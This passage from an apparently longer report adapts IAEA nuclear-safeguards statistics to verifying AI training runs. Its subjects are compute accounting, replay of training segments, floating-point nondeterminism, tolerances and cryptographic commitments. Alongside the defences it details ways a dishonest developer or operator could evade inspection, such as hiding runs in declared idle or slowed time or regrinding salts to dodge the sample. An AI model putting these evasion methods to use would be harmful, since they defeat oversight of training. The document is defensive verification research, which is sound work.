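For a plant that makes fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides, the manual gives standard deviations of 3.3 kg of plutonium for MUF, 5.2 kg for D and 4.6 kg for MUF−D. D has the largest error because it contains the operator's measurement errors as well as the inspector's. Most of the operator's errors also appear in MUF, so they cancel in MUF−D. If the operator falsifies every item by the same share and α is 5 per cent, the formula with these figures gives the following chances of detecting a theft of 8 kg.

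| How the operator hides 8 kg | Test on MUF | Test on D | Test on MUF−D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All left as an open shortfall | 79% | 5% | 54% |
| Half as a shortfall, half in false records | 34% | 19% | 54% |
| All in false records | 5% | 45% | 54% |

An operator who diverts material and knows that the inspector tests only MUF will falsify the records and face no more risk than an honest operator. If the inspector tests MUF−D, the chance of detection is the same whether or not the operator falsifies the records. But that chance is only 54 per cent for the diversion of a whole significant quantity, and lowering the false-alarm rate, α, to 1 per cent cuts it to 28 per cent.

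Taking more samples hardly helps at this plant because the systematic errors in D alone amount to 4.9 kg. With the manual's figures, 24 samples give a 31 per cent chance of detecting 8 kg through D, 240 samples give 46 per cent, and 2,400 give 49 per cent, which is also the limit. The manual's planners wanted a β of 5 per cent, found that no sample size would achieve it, and accepted a β of about 50 per cent with 240 samples.

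At the manual's uranium fuel plant, by contrast, about 40 samples are enough for a β of 5 per cent. The goal quantity there is 1,500 kg, about five times the systematic error of 296 kg. At the plutonium plant, it is only 1.6 times the systematic error. For both α and β to be 5 per cent, M has to be at least 3.29 standard deviations (twice 1.645). It is worth checking whether the systematic error alone breaks that rule before calculating a sample size.

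### Testing items and totals together

In *Attributes Sampling*, Avenhaus and Canty (1996) write that variables sampling, unlike pure attribute sampling, can produce false alarms. Pure attribute sampling assumes that defects are unmistakable, so its false alarm probability is zero. In practice, the IAEA tests each measured item against a limit of three standard deviations, which produces a few false alarms. Researchers have asked whether inspectors should also test the total from the same measurements.

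The store of 100 drums shows why they might. Suppose the operator takes 10 kg in all, the random error is 0.2 kg per drum, there is no systematic error, and the inspector measures 25 drums. If the operator takes 1 kg from each of ten drums, the item tests have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss and a test on the total has a 69 per cent chance. If the operator takes 0.1 kg from every drum, the chances are 14 per cent for the item tests and 80 per cent for the test on the total. An inspector who runs both has a good chance of detecting the loss in either case, without measuring more drums. Running both also raises the false alarm rate from 3 per cent for the item tests alone to about 8 per cent, unless the inspector relaxes the limits.

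*Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2019) compares item tests, a test on the total, and both together, analytically and by simulation. A related paper, *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests*, investigates whether adding a test on each stratum's total would let the IAEA take smaller samples and still reach the required detection probability. The IAEA's sampling plans have so far assumed item tests only, so the planned sample sizes don't include the protection that the D statistic would add.

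### When the plant is too big for the balance

The error in a balance grows with the amount of material the plant processes, while the significant quantity stays at 8 kg. The IAEA expects a standard deviation of 0.3 per cent of throughput at a uranium fuel plant, 0.5 per cent at a plutonium fuel plant and 1 per cent at a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel. It derived these values from operating experience in the 1970s, and they were unchanged in 2022.

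Japan's power companies expect Rokkasho to separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, according to the campaign group SRS Watch (2023). A measurement error of one per cent would be 66 kg, or eight significant quantities. By the 3.29 rule, a loss would have to reach 217 kg, or 27 significant quantities, for an annual balance to detect it with 95 per cent probability. These figures are projections from a general standard, because the plant has run only in tests. Matsukubo, writing in *Reference Material* about Japan's plutonium as of the end of 2024, still described the plant as unfinished.

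The older and smaller plant at Tokai separated 259 kg in 2004, and its MUF that year was 1.0 kg, according to *Data* from CNIC, a Japanese anti-nuclear group. With the same 1 per cent measurement error, the uncertainty is 2.6 kg and the detectable loss is 8.5 kg. An annual balance therefore nearly meets the IAEA's goal at Tokai's 2004 output but misses it by a factor of 27 at Rokkasho's planned output.

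Lyman (2005), a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, made the critics' case in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* He used a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that put the detectable loss at Rokkasho at 246 kg. The IAEA once used the same formula to set a more realistic goal for such plants, but Lyman found no mention of that goal in its rules from 1991 on. He suspected that dropping it helped to conceal how poor the balances were. He also wanted the IAEA to tolerate more false alarms, as airports do.

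Accepting more false alarms would not make an annual balance at Rokkasho useful for detecting a loss of 8 kg. With an error of 66 kg and a false alarm probability (α) of 5 per cent, the chance of detecting that loss is only 6 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, inspectors would have to accept an alarm in 94 per cent of years when nothing is missing.

Lyman's examples from working plants also show how long a discrepancy can last. By January 2003, the Tokai plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, which Dawn reported was 206 kg less than the estimated content of the spent fuel. An official blamed mostly measurement and miscalculation. Japan later attributed 12 kg to fuel cladding, 106 kg to liquid waste and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the figures so precisely. Much of the gap probably arose because reactor owners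 calculate the plutonium in spent fuel instead of measuring it. Ehinger and Johnson report that studies of Tokai's records found a different bias for each type of reactor. Systematic error of this kind accumulates year after year.

At the fuel plant on the same site, MUF had reached about 69 kg by 1994. The operator believed that the plutonium was stuck inside the equipment, but could measure it there only to within about 15 per cent, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the theft of a significant quantity. The IAEA asked the operator to cut open the sealed boxes where the work took place, but the operator refused until the discrepancy became public. Cleaning out and replacing the equipment took more than two years, cost $100 million, and reduced MUF to below 10 kg. The plutonium had apparently been in the equipment all along, but the material balance could not show that.

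### The IAEA's answers

The IAEA relies on more than one balance a year at such plants. *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014), a paper for an IAEA symposium, acknowledges that standard accounting would not give high confidence of timely detection at four large Japanese plutonium plants. The remedy is near real time accountancy, in which the operator continuously updates the figures and closes the balance much more often, estimating the material inside the equipment each time.

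If Rokkasho's year were divided into 50 balances, each would cover 132 kg with an error of 1.3 kg, counting only the error in the flow. The detectable loss would fall to 4.3 kg, so inspectors would probably notice 8 kg disappearing in one week. A thief who took the same 8 kg at 160 grams a week would not trigger an alarm in any single week, and inspectors would have to add the balances up again. If the weekly errors are independent, the total error is 9 kg and the detectable loss is about 31 kg. If the same calibration error affects all 50 weeks, the total error is 66 kg, as before. Frequent balances are therefore much better at detecting a sudden theft than a slow one.

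Frequent balances are also hard to carry out. Lyman notes that a full stocktaking takes about a week, so a weekly balance must rely on estimates of the plutonium still in the process. Ehinger and Johnson, who are more sympathetic to the IAEA, report that researchers studied the method at Tokai from 1978 but inspectors did not use it until 1991. A major difficulty was that the operator had no reliable figures for its own measurement errors.

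Inspectors also monitor the process. At a small German plant in Karlsruhe, they copied the readings of 25 tanks from chart recorders and used them to resolve discrepancies. To hide a removal, the operator would have had to falsify several charts consistently. At Rokkasho, the IAEA selected nearly 100 tanks as relevant to safeguards. Seals and cameras make it harder still to remove material undetected, and the Japanese government cites them when critics bring up the amount of material unaccounted for (MUF). The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC) replies that material balances remain the core of the system.

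These measures give inspectors a chance to see someone removing plutonium, but they don't make the total more accurate, so a missing 8 kg is no easier to detect from the accounts. The accident at Thorp, a British plant that extracted plutonium from spent fuel, is a reason not to expect too much of them. A broken pipe leaked liquid containing 190 kg of plutonium, and about eight months passed before anyone noticed, although the operator had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational. The accounting staff did notice before the safety instruments gave any sign, but nobody at Thorp was trying to hide the leak. Lyman also quotes the designers of Rokkasho's safeguards, who considered the open cooperation of the operator and the state the most important factor in their success. Inspectors can't count on that cooperation from a state that is stealing plutonium, or from a government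 that is racing a rival to train a model.

### A balance for chips

Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator has to explain what its chips did, is a material balance in all but name:

unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours declared

A material balance for compute has no inventory terms, because nobody can store a chip-hour. The inspector can count both the chips and the hours if all the chips are on the register. The declared chip-hours include training, answering users' requests, repairs and idle time.

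An operator could hide a run by leaving the hours unexplained, which corresponds to a loss in MUF, or by overstating how long the declared work took, which corresponds to a loss in D. Timed replays would address the second method. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 units of chip time and the operator declares 940 for training and 40 for repairs, leaving 20 unexplained. If replays of a random sample indicate that the declared training needed only 900 units, the inspector's balance leaves 60 unexplained. The D statistic applies here because chip-hours, unlike deviations in replayed weights, add up as kilograms do.

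Size is again the difficulty, because a small percentage error in a large total can hide a whole training run. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a cluster can perform 10²⁸ operations a year, which by Shavit's figures would need about 314,000 H100 chips. If the balance is uncertain by 2 per cent, the uncertainty is 2 × 10²⁶ operations, 20 times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. If the 2 per cent is one standard deviation, the smallest reliably detectable amount under the 3.29 rule is 6.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A hidden run of 10²⁵ operations would use 0.1 per cent of the year's capacity, nearly the same share as 8 kg of Rokkasho's planned output. The operator could fit it in by interrupting the declared work for 86 seconds a day throughout the year.

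Most of the uncertainty would come from estimating how long the declared work should take. Chips in a large cluster wait for data from one another, and they sometimes fail and force a restart. Failures vary from day to day, so their effect partly averages out over a year. An inspector who times replays on a small trusted cluster also faces a systematic error, because the original work ran on many more chips and lost more time to communication. If the inspector's allowance for this is 2 per cent too high, the same error affects every segment, and further replays won't correct it.

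The remedies resemble those for plutonium. Inspectors could calibrate their timings by running a known job on the operator's full cluster, much as they measure standards of known content. They could have idle chips switched off and sealed, so that the operator could not adjust the material unaccounted for (MUF) by reporting false idle time. Meters on the chips or their power supply could record activity, if inspectors could trust the meters.

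Closing the balance every day would expose a run that took a large share of the cluster for a short time. A run of 10²⁵ operations in a single day would use 37 per cent of that day's capacity. If the same run were spread over the year at 86 seconds a day, the benefit of daily balances would depend on whether the errors were independent from one day to the next. If they were, the error for the year would fall from 2 × 10²⁶ to about 10²⁵ operations, and the detectable amount would fall to 3.4 × 10²⁵. If they all came from the same wrong allowance, daily balances would not reduce the annual error.

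Missing chip time is also harder to investigate than missing plutonium. At Tokai, the operator could eventually open the equipment and recover most of the missing plutonium. Nobody can go back and observe what chips were doing during a past hour, so a discrepancy that the records don't resolve may stay unresolved.

A compute balance would be much more useful for smaller clusters. In a cluster that can perform 10²⁶ operations a year, the same 2 per cent is 2 × 10²⁴. A hidden run of 10²⁵ would be five times as large, and the inspector would almost certainly detect it. In the large cluster, the inspector could meet the 3.29 rule for the same run only by knowing the balance to within 0.03 per cent, about 33 times more accurately than the IAEA expects of a plant like Rokkasho.

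## Floating-point differences and honest faults in replay

To tell a partial defect from an honest error, inspectors need to know how large honest errors get. For a scale, they can find out by weighing standards of known mass. In a replay, the instrument is a computer. Because computers round numbers, repeating the same calculation often gives a different answer.

### Why two honest computers disagree

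Computers usually store a model's weights as floating-point numbers, keeping a fixed number of significant digits and rounding off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a more extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

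Each training step involves an enormous number of such sums, and the order of addition depends on the hardware. An ordinary processor adds a long list from one end to the other. A graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that trains most large models, splits the list across thousands of lanes and combines the partial sums in its own pattern. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other causes of disagreement. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Some treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero. Random number generators also differ, so the same seed can produce different draws on different chips.

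The order of addition also depends on how the developer spreads the work over a cluster. The chips can divide up the batch, the model's matrices or the text itself, and each adds up its own share before the cluster combines the results. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement the parallelism layout. Moving from two chips to four splits the sums in different places, which changes how they round. The software also often chooses between several versions of an operation by timing them, and each version may add in a different order.

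Repeating a computation on an unchanged setup often gives the same result. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical bits every time. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found the same when running trained language models, as long as the chip model, the software, the number format and the number of chips sharing each matrix stayed fixed. Training is harder to repeat because, in some of its operations, many parts of the chip add to the same total in the order they finish, which can vary between runs.

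### How a rounding difference grows

A difference in the last digit of one weight slightly changes the model's error on the next batch, which changes the next adjustment to the other weights. As a simple model, suppose rounding adds a difference of size r at every step, and training enlarges the existing difference by 1 per cent per step. After n steps the difference is

r × (1.01ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

This is about 170r after 100 steps and 2.1 million r after 1,000. Without the enlargement, it would be at most 100r and 1,000r. The actual growth rate depends on the model, the settings and the stage of training, so an inspector would have to measure it.

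Rhyner and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on an Nvidia chip and again on an AMD chip. Both runs used 4-bit numbers, the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The two runs' losses differed from the first step onward. The median gap was 0.75 per cent on web text and 1.19 per cent on computer code, and the largest gaps were 13 and 20 per cent. In another test, a run that changed its layout every 40 steps exactly matched a single-chip run until the first change, then drifted from it by up to 4.2 per cent.

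Coarser number formats make the effects of floating-point differences worse. When Rhyner and colleagues split a model over four chips instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the accuracy of one finished model with seven billion parameters varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the batch size and the number and generation of GPUs.

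An inspector who repeated a whole run would therefore probably get a noticeably different model. Replaying a single segment limits the difference, because the inspector starts from the developer's recorded checkpoint and the difference can grow only during that segment.

The 2021 proof-of-learning scheme allowed for the remaining difference by setting a tolerance, ε, on the Euclidean distance between the recorded and replayed weights. Shavit notes that ε has to depend on the hardware noise and the number of steps in the segment. Later work found that a dishonest trainer could defeat this test.

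### Why replay error is unlike a scale's error

When an inspector weighs drums, the random errors in separate weighings are independent and fall on both sides of zero. The inspector can estimate their typical size by calibration, and the operator can't choose them. Any of these properties may not hold for the errors that arise in replaying a training run.

If a developer trained on AMD chips and the inspector replays on Nvidia chips, the same rounding differences affect every segment. This resembles the systematic error of a badly calibrated scale, which doesn't average out with more measurements. Repeating a replay on the same machine may not help either, because it can return the same bits.

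The distance in the tolerance test also can't be negative, so honest errors don't cancel when an inspector adds up distances from many segments. Differences in individual weights can be positive or negative, but they may not centre on zero. For example, a chip that turns very small numbers into zero always errs in the same direction.

The size of the error is hard to determine. *SciCheck* reports tests in which verifiers replayed segments of their own honest runs. For one type of small image network, the largest honest error ranged from 0.5 to 8.4 per cent of the distance the weights had travelled, depending on the verifier's run.

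The developer also has some control over the error, because it chooses the chips, software, layout and segment length, which all affect how much noise the inspector has to allow for. A nuclear operator could similarly use an inaccurate scale, but the IAEA sets the accuracy it expects from each type of plant. An agreement on AI could prescribe the training setup in the same way.

These differences make it hard to justify the IAEA's limit of three standard deviations. That limit gives one false alarm in about 740 measurements only if the errors follow a bell curve. If the shape of the curve is unknown, the best general guarantee is Cantelli's inequality, which puts the chance of exceeding the average by k standard deviations at no more than 1/(1 + k²), or one in ten for k = 3. If all segments share the same error, an honest run might pass every replay or fail nearly all of them. The limit also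 doesn't catch a developer who keeps the error in each false segment just below it.

### Exact replay

Two scales never agree perfectly, but two computers that perform the same operations in the same order, with the same rounding, produce exactly the same bits. If a replay meets these conditions, the inspector can set the tolerance to zero and treat any difference as a defect. A developer could no longer hide a tiny change in every segment, because the first replay would expose it. The attribute formula would then be enough, and the inspector would not need anything like the D statistic.

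The simplest way to achieve this is to replay on the same type of chip with the same software, using operations that add numbers in a fixed order. Xia and colleagues did this for fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. They replayed 900 steps on each of two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and 300 steps on a model with 14 billion. All 2,100 steps matched bit for bit. With the fixed order, the models' accuracy stayed within 0.011 percentage points of ordinary training. A software update may break the match, because PyTorch, a widely used training library, guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform. It also stops with an error if an operation has no repeatable version.

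Matching results across different types of chip takes more work. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method in which the developer records how its numbers were rounded so that the verifier can round them the same way. Su and colleagues calculated that the method needs about 1,149 times as much storage as their own, which tolerates small differences.

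*Verde* (2025) instead introduced RepOps, a software library that fixes the order of every sum on all supported hardware. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn used it to train a language model from scratch. They made every chip follow the same rounding rules, which had to match those of the least capable chip. Because Apple's GPUs turn very small numbers into zero, the other chips had to do the same. The software also calculates each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence, and keeps the training data in the same order however many chips take part. An auditor can therefore replay a step of the 48-chip run on one machine by working through each chip's share in turn and adding the results in the cluster's order.

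Rhyner and colleagues removed the rounding instead of fixing the order. Their 4-bit numbers are multiples of 0.5 up to 6, and each block of 32 numbers shares a scale. If all the scales are equal, every number is a whole number of half-units no larger than 12, and the product of two is at most 144. The chip adds these products in a format that holds whole numbers exactly up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. It could therefore add more than 116,000 products in any order without rounding. Real scales differ, so the software checks a limit on each sum:

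Σ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

Here aₖ and bₖ are the whole numbers that the chip multiplies. If the sum of the products' absolute values is below the limit, no partial sum needs rounding, except at extreme scales, which the software checks separately. If the sum isn't below the limit, the software recomputes the result with a slower, exact method. In training on web text, at least 99.2 per cent of the results were within the limit. The overall procedure gave identical weights on AMD and Nvidia chips, and in runs that changed layout partway through.

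| Work | Results match across | Largest test | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Repeated runs on the same chip type and software | 300 steps of fine-tuning, 14 billion parameters | 13–77% more time per step |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Ordinary processors, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs | Full training on 400 billion tokens, 1.6 billion parameters | 5.2–6.8 times the running time |
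| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and Nvidia GPUs, and different layouts | 200 steps, 8 billion parameters | 12–77% more time per step than ordinary 4-bit training |

In Xia and colleagues' tests, the overhead rose with the length of the texts. For the model with seven billion parameters, it was 13 per cent at 512 tokens and 50 per cent at 2,048. Other engineers report much lower figures. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2 per cent for Megatron Core, a library for large training runs that repeats a run exactly if its layout doesn't change. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it used repeatable operations throughout training "with minimal performance overhead". The wide range suggests that the overhead depends heavily on engineering.

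The slowdown affects every step, including those that nobody replays. On Shavit's run of 314 chip-years, a 13 per cent slowdown adds about 41 chip-years, compared with about nine for replaying 3 per cent of the run. Exact replay would be much easier to negotiate if developers already wanted it for other reasons, and some do. DeepSeek uses repeatable operations for debugging. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project of the University of Michigan and ByteDance, compares runs bit by bit to find faults in large training runs.

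The published tests are still far smaller than the training runs an agreement would cover. Donaghy and colleagues' model took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, roughly 2,600 times less than the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Rhyner and colleagues used at most four chips. DeepSeek's work is the best evidence that repeatable training is practical for a leading model, but DeepSeek was repeating its own work. An outside inspector would also need the developer's exact software and a way to reproduce the sums of a very large cluster on a small one. Donaghy and colleagues showed how to do the latter for 48 chips.

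### Tolerances set by experiment

Where exact replay is too expensive, inspectors can set the tolerance by measuring the errors in honest replays. *SciCheck*'s verifier replays its own run and multiplies the largest error by ten. *SciCheck* tested this on 135 honest runs for each of three types of small network. The full procedure rejected none for two of the types. For the image networks, it rejected six runs (4.4 per cent), about four of them because of the replay, and three of those four depended on how the verifier's own run had turned out. When *SciCheck* repeated the tests at that model size with new verifier runs, replay rejected no honest runs. One calibration run is therefore too few to set a reliable tolerance. Multiplying by ten is also generous, since an honest error of 8.4 per cent becomes a tolerance of 84 per cent.

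In OVIG, Su and colleagues' system, the verifier sorts the differences between the two sets of gradients by size and takes the values at a series of percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. An interval passes only if every value is within its own limit, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the gradient. This profile is more likely than a single overall distance to reveal a large deviation in a few weights.

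The researchers set the limits using the first 100 steps of each run, when honest differences tend to be largest, and tested them on the next 3,000. Without the safety factor of three that OVIG normally adds, the limits rejected at most 0.433 per cent of honest steps. With the factor, limits from one setup rejected an average of 0.055 per cent of honest intervals when reused in another. Switching between three types of GPU caused no false rejections, but limits calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 1.1 per cent of intervals from a set of general instructions. An inspector would therefore need to recalibrate when the type of data changes, which happens several times in the training of a modern language model.

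### Crashes, corrupted data and missing records

The IAEA manual distinguishes measurement errors from mistakes, such as an incorrectly copied number. Better instruments reduce only the measurement errors. Exact replay likewise removes rounding noise but not the honest faults in a training run.

Large clusters break down often enough that restarts are routine. Donaghy and colleagues' run lasted 29.5 days, including 1.7 days spent fixing failures and other engineering problems. After a crash, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. This need not affect a replay. In Rhyner and colleagues' tests, runs that stopped and resumed on the same chip matched an uninterrupted run exactly, even without their exact sums. A restart causes problems for the replay if the cluster comes back with fewer chips and the log doesn't record the new layout, or if the checkpoint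 is incomplete, for instance if it lacks the state of the random number generator or the position in the data. Xia and colleagues' checkpoints include both.

Zhou and colleagues report that software bugs and hardware glitches can corrupt a large training run and go unnoticed until much later. If a chip returned one wrong sum, the developer's recorded weights came from a computation that differs from the declared one. An inspector will get a mismatch every time they replay the segment, and the developer can't reproduce its own result either. The same happens if training used a damaged data file that the developer later repaired.

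If a checkpoint is missing, the inspector can't start a replay from it. Excusing the gap would let a dishonest developer delete the checkpoints around its false segments, so Xia and colleagues' system treats missing records as grounds for rejection. Exact replay allows a milder rule, under which the inspector starts from the previous checkpoint, replays both segments and compares the result with the next surviving checkpoint. This takes twice the computation but is just as strict. If the replay only had to match within a tolerance, the inspector would have to allow more drift over the longer stretch.

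### Three hundred chances of a false alarm

Because the IAEA counts a single defect as a detection, the chance of a false alarm grows with the sample. If each replay of an honest segment fails with probability a, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n replays fails is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If each replay has a 0.1 per cent false alarm rate and a single alarm flags the run, an inspector who does 300 replays would wrongly flag 26 per cent of honest runs (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰).

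| False alarm rate per replay | Where the rate comes from | Honest runs flagged in 300 replays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.017% | Rate needed for a 5% limit | 5% |
| 0.1% | Example above | 26% |
| 0.135% | Three standard deviations on a bell curve | 33% |
| 0.433% | Worst case for Su and colleagues, without the safety factor | 73% |
| 1.1% | Worst case for Su and colleagues, with limits from other data | 96% |

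Shared errors would change these figures, because false alarms would then cluster in a few runs instead of spreading over many.

Showing that a tolerance meets the 5 per cent limit would take a lot of testing. An inspector would need about 17,500 independent honest replays with no failures to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.017 per cent. With 3,000 replays, the number of test steps in each of Su and colleagues' setups, even a perfect record would only show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. For their payment rules, Su and colleagues assume that an honest company fails an audit 0.5 per cent of the time. In their example of 25 replayed intervals, that requires a failure rate of 0.02 per cent per interval. If the rate were 1.1 per cent, as it was when they reused limits from other data, 24 per cent of honest companies would fail and lose money.

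The same arithmetic applies to honest faults. If ten of a run's 10,000 segments contain an unrecorded fault, 300 replays have a 26 per cent chance of selecting at least one of them. Su and colleagues' formula for false rejections is the hypergeometric formula that the IAEA uses to find empty drums, applied to honest segments that would fail a replay. A sample large enough to catch a few false segments will also catch a few honest but faulty ones, so the rules for handling a failed replay matter as much as the tolerance.

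### From a mismatch to a conclusion

When IAEA inspectors find an inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what they observe, the agency calls it a *discrepancy* and first looks for an innocent explanation. If inspectors can't resolve a discrepancy of one significant quantity or more, the IAEA treats it as a possible *anomaly*, an unusual condition that might result from diversion or that prevents the IAEA from ruling diversion out. It draws a conclusion about the state only after further investigation. Its Board of Governors can then find the state in breach of its obligations and report it to the United Nations Security Council.

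After a failed replay, an inspector could repeat it on a second machine, in case the first was faulty, and then repeat it with the developer's type of chip, software and layout. If the mismatch came from rounding, it should then shrink or disappear. If it stays the same, the developer's record is wrong, either because of a fault or on purpose.

A second random sample would help separate those two explanations. Suppose the inspector replays another 300 segments of a 10,000-segment run. The chance of finding another failure is about 26 per cent if the run contains only ten honest faults, and about 95 per cent if it contains 100 false segments. A rule that raises an alarm only when both samples contain a failure would flag about 7 per cent of the honest runs instead of 26, and catch about 90 per cent of the dishonest ones instead of 95. The inspector would need the second sample only for runs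 that fail the first.

With exact replay, the two sides can also find where a mismatch began. *Verde* proposes a procedure called refereed delegation, in which two parties who disagree about a computation narrow the dispute until a referee has to check only a small piece of it. If the developer and the inspector each record a fingerprint of the weights after every step, they can compare the fingerprints halfway through the segment. If those match, the first difference is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. By repeating this on the half that contains the difference, they can find the first differing step in a 100-step segment with seven comparisons. They can then search within that step for the first operation that differs, and the referee recomputes only that operation. This doesn't work when results only have to match within a tolerance, because two honest parties may already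 differ after the first step.

The location of the first difference is a clue to its cause. If the two sides disagree about the batch, the developer may have swapped documents or had a damaged file. If they agree on everything up to one multiplication on one chip, a hardware glitch is more likely, and the inspector can check whether that chip failed elsewhere. A developer could still blame a deliberate change on a glitch that nobody can repeat. The inspector would then have to judge whether the unexplained differences could add up to the goal quantity, as the IAEA does when it compares a discrepancy with a significant quantity.

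## Fixing the records before the sample is drawn

Every sample size so far is valid only if the false items are already false when the inspector draws the sample, and stay false afterwards. In the IAEA manual's store of 12,000 containers, an operator who steals 1,500 kg empties 75 of them, and a sample of 470 will include about three of those on average. If the operator sees the selection the evening before the inspection and can refill those three, it returns 60 kg, keeps 1,440 kg and passes. The sample is as large and as random as before, but it no longer gives a 95 per cent chance of detection. Xia and colleagues attach the same condition to their formula for training steps, which holds only if the developer can no longer change which steps are false by the time the random numbers are generated.

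### Lists, mailboxes and seals

The IAEA receives an itemised list with each stocktaking. No two batches on the list may have the same identifier in the same accounting area at the same time, so one drum can't stand for two entries. Handing over the list commits the operator to a claim about each drum before inspectors choose which claims to test.

Such a list covers a single day, so it misses any batch that a fuel plant receives and ships between two stocktakings. For these plants, the IAEA can arrange *mailbox declarations*. The operator sends its figures for receipts, material in process, finished product and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, for example daily. In a *short notice random inspection*, inspectors arrive on a random date with little warning and compare the plant with the entries already in the mailbox. The operator therefore has to write each entry without knowing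 whether inspectors are about to check it.

The inspectors are now sampling days as well as drums, so their chance of selecting a false entry depends on how often they come and how long the evidence lasts. If a missing batch would be noticeable on ten of a plant's 250 working days, and inspectors come on five random days, they have a 19 per cent chance of visiting on at least one of those ten days.

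Short notice matters because it gives an operator less time to hide missing material. For routine inspections under the standard agreement, the IAEA usually gives at least 24 hours' notice for plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and at least a week for others. A week may be long enough for an operator who is missing ten fuel assemblies to borrow ten from another plant, show them to the inspectors, and return them before the inspectors visit that plant.

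The IAEA calls this borrowing and lists it among the known ways to conceal a diversion. Inspectors can counter it by visiting both plants at the same time, or nearly so, since an assembly can't be in two places at once. At fuel plants, short-notice random inspections can replace these visits. Random inspections don't work equally well everywhere, and when the IAEA plans its inspections in a state, it considers whether conditions there allow them.

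Seals and cameras cover the periods when no inspector is present. Some of the IAEA's seals contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of fibre-optic cable and records every opening. Others are single-use and have unique markings. Inspectors have to examine the seal, the way it is attached and the container, because a thief could leave the seal alone and cut through the back of the container. Inspectors can also seal material they have not yet measured, to "freeze" it until they measure it.

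A broken seal doesn't prove theft, since people also break seals by accident or in an emergency, so inspectors measure the material to find out. An intact seal shows only that the drum's contents haven't changed since the inspector sealed it, and the drum may have been half empty then.

### Commit, seal, draw, replay

For a training log, a cryptographic *commitment* serves as a seal. The developer runs a file through a hash function, which produces a short string called a fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can practically construct a second file with the same one. The developer can hand over a checkpoint's fingerprint without revealing the weights. If the developer later reveals the file, the inspector can confirm that it is the same one. Xia and colleagues mix a random number, called a salt, into each record, so that nobody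 can guess a record's contents and confirm the guess by comparing fingerprints.

Their protocol, adapted here to an audit of whole segments, runs in this order:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the code, the settings, the starting weights and the data. The two sides also agree on the sampling rule and the number of replays.
2. During training, the developer commits to each step's record and to each complete checkpoint. Each fingerprint also covers the one before it, which fixes the order.
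3. After the last step, the developer combines all the fingerprints into one, the seal, together with the number of steps and the fingerprint of the finished model. The inspector acknowledges the seal and notes the time.
4. Both sides wait for the next number from a public source of randomness and use it to calculate which segments to replay.
5. The developer opens the checkpoints and data for those segments. The inspector checks them against the fingerprints, replays the segments and compares the results with the sealed records.

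The developer can show that a given segment is one of the 10,000 under the seal without opening the rest of the log. If it combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one is left, 14 fingerprints are enough to show this.

Stages 3 and 4 must not overlap. Xia and colleagues calculate the selection from both the public number and the seal, so a developer who could still replace the seal after seeing the number could change one salt, recalculate the selection, and repeat until it missed every false segment. With 100 false segments and 296 replays, about one attempt in 20 would succeed, and each attempt would require only some hashing and no training. The inspector therefore has to accept a single seal for each run before the number exists. Xia and colleagues propose drand, a service in which several organisations jointly generate public random numbers,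 although their main tests used random numbers from a local computer. Rival governments would have good reason to insist on a public source, so that neither side could choose the number.

In a run that lasts months, the parties also have to decide how often to seal the records. Jin and colleagues recommend that the client select nothing until the provider has submitted all its commitments. A provider that can observe early audits may learn how often the client checks and which parts it prefers, and move its tampering elsewhere. But if the client waits, the developer must store every checkpoint until the end, and the inspector discovers a forbidden run only once the model exists. *SciCheck* avoids both problems by drawing a sample after each pass through the data. Working in instalments, as mailbox declarations also do, should lose little protection if the parties have fixed the number of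 replays in advance and every draw is uniform, because earlier selections then don't help the developer predict the next one.

Shavit's chips use the same principle by saving copies of the weights in their memory at random moments. If the owner knew the schedule, it could load fake weights just before each copy. Shavit also wants developers to commit to their logs without knowing every test the inspector will run, and notes that the IAEA doesn't disclose all its detection methods. Secret tests would be harder to negotiate than a secret selection, because a government accused on the basis of a secret test could dispute it.

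### What a fingerprint leaves open

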